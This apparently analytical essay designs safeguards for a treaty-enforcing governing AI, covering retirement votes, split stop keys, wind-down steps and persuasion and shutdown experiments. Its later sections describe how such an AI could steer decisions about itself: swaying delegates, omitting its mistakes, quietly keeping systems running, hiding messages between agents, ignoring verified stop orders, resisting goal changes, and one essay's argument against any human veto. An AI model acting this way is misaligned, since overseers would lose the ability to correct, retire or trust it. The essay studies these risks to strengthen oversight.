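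Some American states ask voters at regular intervals whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* explains this as a way to bypass legislatures, which might otherwise block reforms that reduce their own power. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* counts fourteen states that require this vote. Five hold it every ten years, one every sixteen and eight every twenty. The last vote to produce a convention was in Rhode Island in 1984.

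That record could mean that voters are mostly satisfied with their constitutions, or that they fear what a convention might do. But officials have also found ways to weaken the rule. Oklahoma is supposed to ask voters at least every twenty years and has not asked since 1970. Its governor has ordered a vote for April 2027, and Ballotpedia reports a dispute with the attorney general over who has the authority to do so. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted yes than no, but neither state held a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* attributes this to the legislatures, which argued that the law required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so skipping the question had the same effect as voting no.

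Alaska's voters approved a constitutional convention in 1970, but a court ordered a new vote because the ballot wording had made a convention sound compulsory, and the proposal lost. A mandate should therefore fix the wording of the question and the method of counting votes, and specify who will ask the question if the responsible body does not. Unlike Oklahoma's clause, the expiry date puts pressure on that body to ask, because the AI's authority would end if the question were ignored.

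Founders may prefer to end the AI's authority when it has achieved its purpose, rather than on a date, but the risk is that its authority never ends. In Bosnia, an international High Representative has supervised the peace agreement since the war ended in 1995, with powers to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 2008 the governments overseeing the office set conditions for closing it, one of which was their own positive assessment of the situation. *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Christian Schmidt, who holds the post, announced in May that he would leave. Kosmo's *Hoher Repräsentant Schmidt kündigt Rückzug an* adds that Schmidt had hoped to close the office, but the reforms needed to close it had not happened. An AI that was to retire "when the threat from engineered pathogens is over" might likewise never retire. Conditions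 work better as grounds for ending the AI's authority before its expiry date than as a substitute for the date.

### Removal only with a successor

Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. Article 67 of the Basic Law, quoted in the Federal Ministry of Justice's *The Federal Government*, requires a majority of all members and at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote. The drafters remembered the Weimar Republic, where parties that could not have governed together could still bring governments down. In September 1932, the Reichstag voted against Franz von Papen's government by 512 to 42, with the Nazis and the Communists both voting against him.

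The Bundestag has voted on such a motion twice. In April 1972 the opposition leader Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one opposition deputy. In October 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt with seven more votes than he needed. The 1972 vote is a warning about any rule that lets a few votes decide who governs, since outsiders need to bribe only those few voters.

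In the pathogen ban, a similar rule would stop the members from dismissing the AI with nobody ready to screen the next day's DNA orders. But it could also keep an AI that most members wanted to replace. If 45 members opposed the present AI but split evenly among three successors, each successor would get only 15 votes. A runoff would solve this only if most of the 45 preferred every successor to the present AI.

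The more serious problem is that few organisations might be able to build a successor. A chancellor's rivals already sit in parliament, but building a rival governing AI may require a frontier company and years of testing. If removal required a successor, the states where those companies are based could block removal by refusing to supply one. The mandate should therefore always allow the members to choose a human inspectorate as the successor, even if it would work more slowly and miss more. Members could keep that option workable by paying for the inspectorate from the start and having it run the whole system for a week every year.

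A new AI could also decide the same cases as the present one for a year before a vote, without power to enforce its decisions. Members would then know where the two disagree. The present AI should not choose the cases. The test would show little about how the new AI would handle rare emergencies.

### When one member leaves

Withdrawal ends the AI's authority only over the member that leaves. If several large members leave, the AI can lose most of its importance without a vote on its future.

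Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a state that wants to leave notifies the others. EU law stops applying to it when an exit agreement takes effect or, if there is none, after two years, unless every government agrees to extend the period. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions that each needed the consent of all 27 remaining members. In April 2019 most of their leaders favoured a longer delay, but France held out for a shorter one, and they settled on the end of October. Nearly half of Britain's exports went to the EU, so leaving without an agreement would have hurt Britain much more than most of the other members, which strengthened the others' bargaining position. Britain could have avoided that outcome by cancelling its notice, since the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2018 that a departing state could do so without anyone's permission.

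Under the pathogen ban, by contrast, a biotechnology power's threat to leave could give it as much influence as a veto. Leaving would put its laboratories beyond the AI's reach, while the remaining members would keep obeying a ban that no longer protected them from that state. A long notice period with continued inspections would reduce this advantage, as would an agreement among the remaining members to stop selling laboratory equipment to any state that leaves. Banning withdrawal would probably achieve less, since a state powerful enough for its departure to matter could leave anyway. A departing member would still have obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but that treaty has no inspectors to check compliance.

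### Keys shared among many holders

A vote to retire the AI has no effect unless somebody can carry it out. One proposal would make the AI's authority depend on a cryptographic key, a secret number that its computers recognise, and divide this key among many holders so that none can use it alone.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret among several holders. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Take the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which passes through 7 when *x* is zero, and give the three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7. A holder with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point can lead to any secret. Requiring three holders takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring 31 takes a curve of degree 30. Real systems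 use very large whole numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the secret.

In the internet's domain name system, seven people from different countries hold shares of a key that protects the backups of the system's master key, and five of them are needed to restore a backup.

For a governing AI, the holders could use their shares in two ways, with opposite defaults. With a stop key, the AI runs until enough holders combine their shares to end its authority. With a permission key, its authority lapses unless enough holders regularly approve it. If either key requires 40 of 60 holders, 21 who refuse can keep the AI running under a stop key or end its authority under a permission key. Drafters could therefore undo the default they chose in the text by building the other one into the hardware.

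Lost shares have the same effect as refusals. If each share has a 1% chance of being lost every year and nobody replaces any, about 36 of the 60 will remain after fifty years. A stop key that needs 40 would then be unusable, and the members might be unable to retire the AI even if they all wanted to.

Holders may also disobey a valid decision. Suppose 31 members vote to retire the AI but the stop key needs 40 shares. The 29 who lost the vote can tell their holders to refuse, so the real threshold is 40. The number of shares required should be somewhat lower than the number of votes required, to allow for lost shares and refusals. This would let a minority stop the AI unlawfully, but members could reverse that more easily than they could repair a stop key that no longer works. A human court would need the power to restart the AI after an unlawful stop.

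Holding a share can itself become a privilege. If the founders gave the shares to the five states that host the AI's data centres, those states could block retirement even if the mandate didn't name them, and amending the text would not take the shares away. States that joined later would have votes but no shares. The mandate should set the same state-neutral rule for choosing holders as for choosing voters, and a fixed schedule for issuing new shares. Whenever new shares are issued, the computers must stop accepting the old key, because former holders may have kept copies of their shares. Holders can use cryptographic methods to create the new key together without any of them seeing the whole key.

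### Winding down in order

The League of Nations had an orderly end. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946), adopted in February while the League still existed, divided the League's functions under treaties into three groups. The UN would take over clerical work, such as keeping the original texts of treaties, because an interruption would harm everyone. One of its councils would decide who should take over technical functions. The Assembly would consider taking on political functions only if the parties to the treaty asked. This left a gap in supervision, which South Africa exploited.

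In April 1946 delegates from 35 governments met to dissolve the League and appointed a nine-member board to oversee the closure and report every three months. Under the League of Nations resolution, the staff had notice for the end of July, but the board could keep as many as it needed to run services until the UN was ready. According to the historian Mumby, most of the technical staff became UN officials, many at the same desks. The last three employees finished in October 1947, eighteen months after the League officially closed.

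For the pathogen ban, the sequence could be as follows:

1. Freeze new powers. From the day of the decision, nobody may copy or retrain the AI or give it new tasks, and it may not impose penalties that would outlast it. Galbraith warns that states whose permission to use force will end in sixty days may step up their attacks to finish in time. An AI, or the officials who work with it, might likewise rush to close laboratories.
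2. Transfer records and duties. Every duty goes to a named recipient, including the supervision of members that would prefer none. When the League handed over its movable property, it drew up an inventory that the UN checked at the transfer (United Nations' *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations*). The AI's own list of what it holds needs an outside check too.
3. Keep essential services running. Companies receive orders for DNA every day, and a week without screening could be long enough for someone to buy a banned sequence. Human inspectors would approve each of the AI's decisions until the replacement system had passed its tests.
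4. Confirm that every copy has lost its authority.
5. Review what happened. The League's auditor stayed in office until the final accounts were complete. The ban's auditors should publish what went wrong, and anyone the AI had penalised should still be able to appeal.

The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody can prove that no copy of an AI's weights remains on some forgotten disk. The search is harder still if the founders stored copies on several continents to protect the AI from disasters. Making the copies powerless is more practical. Laboratories, banks and inspection robots could obey an order only if it came with a certificate that human officials had issued in the past 24 hours. Once the officials stopped issuing certificates, a surviving copy could still send orders, but nobody would have to follow them. Robots that carry a copy on board would also have to be physically counted.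 Whether the AI would cooperate is a separate problem.

If the members are retiring the AI because it has become dangerous, the fourth step has to come first, and the inspectors must manage without a handover. They can do this only if they have received the AI's records daily from the start.

### Should retirement be easier than enlarging the AI's powers?

The main argument for making retirement easier is that members can usually reverse it, while they may never get back a power they have given the AI. Easy retirement should also make reluctant governments more willing to join. Galbraith argues that a permanent member of the Security Council may likewise accept a decision more readily if it can end that decision later.

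Retiring the AI could also have irreversible effects in some cases. If a laboratory releases a virus in the months without enforcement, reappointing the AI will not undo the release. States that opened their laboratories to inspection because their rivals had done the same would lose the protection they had relied on. The members that suffered most from enforcement would also have the strongest reason to organise a vote to dismiss the AI. Even without a vote, the threat of one could influence the AI's work. Galbraith expects anyone carrying out a Council decision to pay close attention to those who can end it. If 21 members could dismiss the AI, the people who maintain it might want it to inspect those 21 leniently.

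These objections apply much more strongly to letting a minority end the AI's authority than to letting a majority do so. Galbraith similarly favours more clauses that allow Council decisions to be ended early, but usually with a higher bar than in the Iran deal, where a single state could act. For the pathogen ban, retiring the AI could require more than half of the members, representing more than half of the population, and granting it new powers could require two-thirds of both. Reinstating a retired AI should also require two-thirds, since it would be a new grant of power.

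The lower threshold would be safest with a slow handover. A majority could vote to retire the AI, but carrying out the decision would take two years, with a second vote after one year to confirm it. A bloc that wanted only to escape one inspection would gain nothing, because the inspection would still take place.

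## Keeping the AI from steering decisions about itself

Holding two votes on retirement doesn't stop the AI from influencing both. An AI whose only aim is to enforce the pathogen ban has a reason to stay in office, because it can't enforce anything once it has retired. It could improve its chances of staying without openly disobeying anyone, since the members would depend on it in four ways when deciding its future.

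| The AI's role | How it could tilt the decision | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter of the rules | It counts abstentions as votes to keep it | A human court with the final say | The judges may rely on the AI's analysis |
| Persuader | It wins over delegates in private conversations | Limits on campaigning | Officials still have to talk to it about their daily work |
| Source of information | It reports the attacks it prevented and leaves out its mistakes | Competing AI advisers | The most persuasive adviser may not be the most accurate |
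| Executor of the result | It stops its visible work but keeps other systems running | Outside inspectors who check that it has stopped | Few people may understand its systems well enough |

### Whose reading of the mandate counts

*Treaty-Following AI* explains how an AI could take its rules from a treaty. The proposal concerns AI agents that each state would use for its own work, such as logistics or intelligence, but a shared enforcer could read its mandate in the same way. An agent would follow its state's instructions unless they required it to break the treaty. Before acting, it would go through these steps:

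1. It looks for possible conflicts between its task and the treaty.
2. If it finds one, it works out the plausible readings of the relevant provision.
3. If the text alone doesn't settle the matter, it consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to break the treaty, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

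The states can choose how the agents interpret the treaty. By default, the agents would apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states can instead write their own rules of interpretation into the treaty and name a body to settle disputes.

A governing AI's mandate should do the latter, at least for clauses about the AI itself. The Vienna rules also consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if their practice shows they agree on its meaning. If sixty governments did not object to the AI's decisions for ten years, they might seem to have agreed to those decisions, and the AI would have widened its powers simply by using them. The mandate could prevent this by stating that silence never counts as agreement.

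Current models can take in a long treaty at once, so the AI's agents could look up the agreed text while they worked. An amendment could then take effect as soon as the members replaced the official copy. An AI trained to have the original constitution as its goal, as in the scheme MacAskill describes for preserving it, would need retraining after every amendment and might resist the retraining. This is a strong reason to keep the mandate's content in a document that the AI consults.

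Replacing the document doesn't guarantee that the AI will follow the new one. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that states would struggle to verify that agents were still running with the agreed text. An AI might also interpret the new text as it did the old one. Before an amendment took effect, the members could agree on how it should change the outcome of several hundred test cases, then check that the AI's answers changed in those cases and no others.

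The AI's explanations would be weaker evidence than its answers. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but hadn't used that method and had relied partly on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so rival states' agents might each find that the treaty favoured their own side. A single governing AI would avoid that conflict, but members would have no other interpretation to compare with its own.

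A human court should have the final say on at least disputes over amendment and retirement, and the AI should have to follow its rulings even when it considers them wrong. These disputes would be rare, and judges could usually decide them from the text and the record of votes. If the court also had to review thousands of decisions on DNA orders, it would soon depend on the AI's summaries.

### What the persuasion experiments found

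*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

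| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by about 4 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

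The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

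When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This supports holding a second vote a year after the first, although the AI could talk to the delegates again in between. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

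Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

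Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder than the experiments suggest.

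This reassurance applies less well to a governing AI. Delegates deciding whether to retire it would want to hear its case, so it would get the kind of open conversation that worked best. It would also need to convince only a few dozen people and would have years rather than weeks to do it. Delegates do have advisers and instructions from their governments, and many would hold firmer views than people taking a paid survey, but nobody has run the experiment on diplomats.

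### Limits on campaigning

The mandate could forbid the AI to discuss its own future in private. Members would send it written questions, and it would publish short answers. Limiting the length of the answers would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and publishing them would give critics time to check each claim. The AI could also submit one statement in its own defence, because a complete ban on such statements would stop it from warning members about a real danger.

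Labelling the AI's statement as AI-generated would do little on its own to reduce its influence. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. A warning about the AI's purpose works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. The AI's statement should therefore open with a notice that the statement argues for keeping the AI in office.

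These limits would be hard to enforce. Officials would still talk to the AI every day about inspections, and a remark that it stopped three dangerous orders that week is both a report and an argument for keeping the AI. Companies and governments that benefit from its decisions could also use other AIs to campaign for it. Extending the limits to those campaigns would restrict political speech, so members might settle for requiring them to disclose who paid for them.

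### Information that the AI does not control

Even an AI that took no part in the debate could influence the vote through its records. If its annual report counted the orders it blocked but not the harmless research it delayed, delegates would judge it on incomplete evidence. AI advisers built by other companies could examine the raw records and publish their own assessments, including their disagreements.

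Competition between AI advisers wouldn't guarantee accurate advice. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but some were more persuasive than others. Delegates who heard several AI advisers might therefore side with the most persuasive one. The advisers could also share a mistake, because developers train their models on similar data. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might hide information in messages to each other. The advisers should therefore receive the records from human officials and have no direct contact with the governing AI.

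Members also need some measurements that no AI has produced. The human inspectorate could place disguised orders for banned DNA and count how many the AI caught. It could also order harmless sequences to see how often the AI blocked legitimate work. The AI might learn to recognise the tests and take more care with them, so inspectors would have to copy real orders closely and keep changing their methods.

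### Whether models accept shutdown and changes to their goals

Under the definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an AI that accepts retirement must stop when asked, must not try to prevent people from asking, and must otherwise do its job competently. The definition applies only in specified circumstances, so a mandate would have to set out when the AI must obey and whose orders count. The definition allows an AI to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A governing AI that found a serious fault in itself should likewise be free to ask for suspension.

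The latest tests of whether AI models obey orders to stop are fairly encouraging. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such an order into recordings of AI agents doing software work and observed how seven current models responded. The models could verify the order by checking a digital signature. They usually complied, but none did so in every test. Some carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine, and a common explanation was that they wanted to finish the task.

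Models generally resisted an order more when they could not check who had sent it. Some of the models that obeyed genuine orders most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake order hidden in a file. A governing AI therefore needs a reliable way to recognise a valid retirement order, and a key shared among many holders could provide one.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that, on average, they rarely sought power or tried to preserve themselves. It also found some resistance to having their goals modified.

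These results are weak evidence of how an AI would behave after governing for twenty years. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would pass their test perfectly. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, and a model might defend a goal more strongly if it acquired that goal in training.

Members would therefore need outside inspectors to confirm that the AI had carried out a retirement order. The inspectors should measure the data centres' power use and network traffic with their own instruments, and test whether the AI's command can still open a laboratory door. They could practise these checks during the week each year when the human inspectorate runs the whole system. A successful drill would be only limited evidence that the AI would comply with a real retirement order, because an AI that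 expects to return after a week has little reason to resist.

### Six tests for a governor beyond human understanding

All these safeguards weaken as the AI's abilities outgrow those of the people who check it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited field, such as verifying treaty compliance. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its authority, and it at least tries to fulfil its mandate. Rost applies six tests of acceptable authority, each tried first on an existing institution.

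| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A risk-scoring program used in American sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, question it and penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
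| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' power to object to EU bills | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Bank regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

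Ending secrecy would not be enough to make the AI legitimate. A company can publish a secret formula, and researchers may learn to read an AI's internal workings, but citizens still can't judge whether the AI's reasoning is acceptable if humans can't understand it. The AI also fails the standard of non-domination. In the republican theory that Rost uses, the ability to interfere with people at will is domination, even if the AI never exercises it.

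Subsidiarity fails because legislatures keep giving new tasks to an AI that does its old ones well, emergencies give it reasons to exceed its limits, and the boundaries between fields are vague. A system that depends on a single AI is also less resilient because it has a single point of failure.

Rost also argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop being independent checks when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who understand monetary policy and can replace its leaders. With such an AI, all three checks depend on whether overseers can evaluate it for themselves, so if they can't, all three fail. The court, the delegates and the inspectors in the pathogen ban would share this weakness.

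One objection is that Rost's result is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, which expects people to understand and contest the power over them, so an AI defined as beyond their understanding was bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the tests. This shows that the tests aren't biased against delegated power in general, but the AI's failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody can follow its reasoning.

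Good design can address some of the failures. Rost suggests using several AIs that check one another, having the mandate's boundaries reviewed independently, and restricting the AI to fields where people can judge it by results. The pathogen ban is hard to judge by results, because twenty years without an attack could be due to the AI or to luck. But much of the ban's daily work, such as comparing DNA orders with a list, doesn't need a superintelligence, so members could limit how capable the AI may become and treat any large upgrade as a new grant of power.

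### Handing authority to AIs that revise their values

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reconsider their values through moral argument, because such AIs could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes without recognising them, and ours is probably doing the same, so an AI that faithfully enforced today's values would preserve our mistakes.

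Under the proposal, people would first need strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, were good at philosophy, and changed their minds only for good reasons. The AIs would also have to prove themselves in less important jobs, such as running a company. To keep one company from building an AI that served the company's own interests, governments could require rival companies' AIs to agree on the plan.

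Bentham's Bulldog rejects a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and anyone can check who won. Members of a governing body often disagree about what it should achieve, and superior skill doesn't determine whose aims should count.

The essay answers the charge of disenfranchisement by arguing that voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use more distant resources. It adds that if conscious digital minds came to outnumber humans, keeping all power in human hands would also exclude most of those affected. This last argument supports giving such minds a say, which an amendment could do, more than it supports leaving humans without a decisive say.

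Letting the AIs revise their principles through moral reflection would avoid locking in the founding values. The AIs could abandon a principle that turned out to be cruel, even if the states that benefited from it objected. But the power to make such changes would belong to the AIs, and humans might never recover it.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule can also lock in bad institutions, and proposes making an early handoff reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the case against a human veto. If the AIs' judgement should prevail whenever humans disagree with it, that includes when humans want to take power back. After decades of reflection, the AIs might sincerely conclude that returning power would be wrong. The process would protect people only if it worked without the AIs' agreement, but then humans would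 still have the final say.

A mandate could use moral reflection and still leave the final say to the members. A panel of reflective AIs, separate from the governing AI, could propose amendments and publish its reasons, and the members would have to vote on each proposal within a year. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore advice they find strange or demanding, such as taking wild animal suffering seriously, and they often would. Bringing a rejected proposal back every ten years would at least give later generations a chance to accept it.

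## Getting today's powerful states to accept the rule

Some governments have companies that could build the governing AI, and some could make the pathogen ban pointless by staying out. Either kind will ask what it gains from a rule that gives it no lasting privilege. The great powers asked the same question about the UN in 1945, and they got the veto. Founders who want to avoid granting a similar privilege will have to offer these governments something else.

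### What a state compares before it joins

Economists call the minimum offer the participation condition, which requires that each state expect to do at least as well inside the arrangement as outside it. A state strong enough to prevent the mandate compares membership with a world that has no mandate, but any other state compares it with standing alone while the others cooperate, which is usually worse.

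Suppose two biotechnology powers, X and Y, expect that in twenty years one of them will be far ahead, but neither knows which. With no mandate, the leader would have 90 units of whatever they both want and the other would have 10. Under a mandate with a state-neutral amendment rule, the leader would have 60 and the other 40. Suppose too that each extra unit matters less than the one before, and that the value of an outcome is the square root of the units. If each state has an even chance of leading, having no mandate is worth as much to it as a certain 40 units, and joining the mandate is worth as much as a certain 49.5, so both should join.

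Now suppose X insists on voting weights that permanently favour it. Y would get 30 units if X led and 45 if Y led. That prospect is worth only 37 to Y, so Y would stay out and X would lose the agreement.

The neutral rule also fails if one side becomes too confident, because a state that puts its own chance of leading at 65% or more does better outside the agreement. If the ban saved each member from a 10-unit loss in an epidemic, that threshold would rise to about 78%. Making the ban more useful can therefore win over a hesitant state without giving it extra votes.

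### Bargains that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains are possible only while nobody knows the outcome, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. The paper argues that these bargains would be lost if people followed the usual advice to delay long-lasting agreements until they understand the world after an intelligence explosion.

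Its main example involves the United States and China, which each have 10 units of resources now. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything, and end up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The table gives the smallest guaranteed amount each would accept instead of the gamble.

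| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 3 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 6,300 | about 2 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 1 | about 900 |

An equal split of 5,000 units each suits both as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. This limit is much higher than for X and Y because here the loser is left with almost nothing.

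Delay shrinks the amount left to bargain over, on average, even if one side is already ahead. Suppose the American chance is 80%, which leaves about 8,400 units, and a year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%. The amount left would be about 9,350 or 6,000, an average of roughly 7,700. Neither side can expect the news to favour it, since it would already have adjusted its estimate. The leading side still has a reason to hold out if the surplus is to be shared in a fixed way, so the weaker side has to offer it a larger share to sign now. Forethought calculates that the weaker side can always offer enough.

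If the founders give the leading power extra votes in return for its signature, they create the kind of privilege they wanted to avoid. Giving it money, or contracts to build the data centres, would do less lasting damage.

Forethought's claim that voluntary deals benefit everyone who signs and harm no one else is doubtful when two governments divide all future resources between them. The United States and China have a reason to be generous to each other because neither knows which of them will lead. But both are sure they will be stronger than Kenya, so this uncertainty gives them no reason to be generous to Kenya. An equal split between the two would give them a permanent privilege. The argument from uncertainty supports a rule that is neutral among sixty members only if the other 58 can withhold something, such as access to their own laboratories and markets.

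A deal also has to hold once the uncertainty ends. If one side is confident of taking nearly everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that no single breach would be decisive, or hand enforcement to AI systems that neither could override, including a jointly built military bound to the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. The obvious weakness is that one side might build up the decisive technology in secret.

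A shorter deal carries less risk. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But renegotiation favours whichever side has grown stronger, so both may compete for a better bargaining position as the deal nears its end.

The main reason to wait is the risk of bad judgement, more than bad luck. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with high inflation and unused to share markets, sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Governments could likewise sign away something whose value they don't yet understand. Forethought therefore proposes several safeguards, mostly with private individuals in mind. Parties would have to show that they understood the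 deal. A court, or a future AI model chosen in advance, could cancel a deal that was unwise given what people could have known at the time. Nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. This cap applies best to a governing AI, because founders can give it one narrow field and keep the rest.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that truly wise deals would look quite different from any described in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the forum post that announced the paper. In a comment on the post, he suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people later to interpret them fairly. A neutral amendment rule applies the same idea more cautiously. The founders would use their present uncertainty to settle who may change the mandate, and leave most of its content open.

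### The "consensus" AI

In another comment under that post, on 15 March 2026, a user named OscarD went much further, proposing that the United States and China jointly build a single "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good", instead of dividing future resources between two camps that might threaten or fight each other. In the simpler version, each country would have a set amount of influence in the AI's "moral parliament", a method of weighing rival moral views. In the more ambitious version, the two governments would agree on some moral principles or just on a process of reflection, train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it act as it saw fit.

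OscarD expects both the United States and China to sign the agreement because each presumably believes its own values are right. Washington would expect honest moral reflection to end in liberalism, and Beijing would expect it to end in socialism with Chinese characteristics, so each would think the deal better than an even bet. The AI could enforce the agreement itself, and the two countries would no longer need to race. OscarD concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider.

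Another commenter, MichaelDickens, replied that if the two governments ever trusted each other that much, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

The bet would also be hard to sustain. At least one government, and perhaps both, would turn out to be wrong, and whichever noticed first would have a strong reason to stop the training while it still could. The result wouldn't be state-neutral either, since two governments would choose the texts for everybody. LawAI's proposal for a joint US-Chinese laboratory would require less of both governments. The laboratory would build one base model, adapt it separately to each country's politics and values, and split the computing power for running it roughly equally. That avoids a contest over whose morality wins, but it wouldn't produce a common enforcer for something like the pathogen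 ban.

### Privileges that fade

A power that refuses to give up an advantage today may agree to lose it later. The EU made such a bargain when it replaced the voting weights of the Nice treaty with its present double majority. Under the Nice weights, Poland and Spain each had 27 votes to Germany's 29, although Germany had about twice as many people as either. In December 2003 the two countries blocked a draft constitution that would have replaced these weights. Spain relented after a change of government the next spring, and Poland, now isolated, accepted a compromise. French and Dutch voters then rejected the constitution, and in June 2007 Poland reopened the argument. Chancellor Angela Merkel threatened to start negotiating a new treaty without Poland, and the governments agreed to delay the change. The old weights stayed in use until the end of October 2014, and until 31 March 2017 any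 member could ask for a vote under them.

Merkel's threat meant that if Poland rejected the new rule, it would face isolation rather than keep the old rule, in a union that was about to send it more regional funding than any other member. The delay also helped, because the ministers who conceded would probably be out of office when the loss took effect. They lost an election that October. When the last date came, the privilege lapsed without a vote, and extending it would have required a treaty change ratified by every member.

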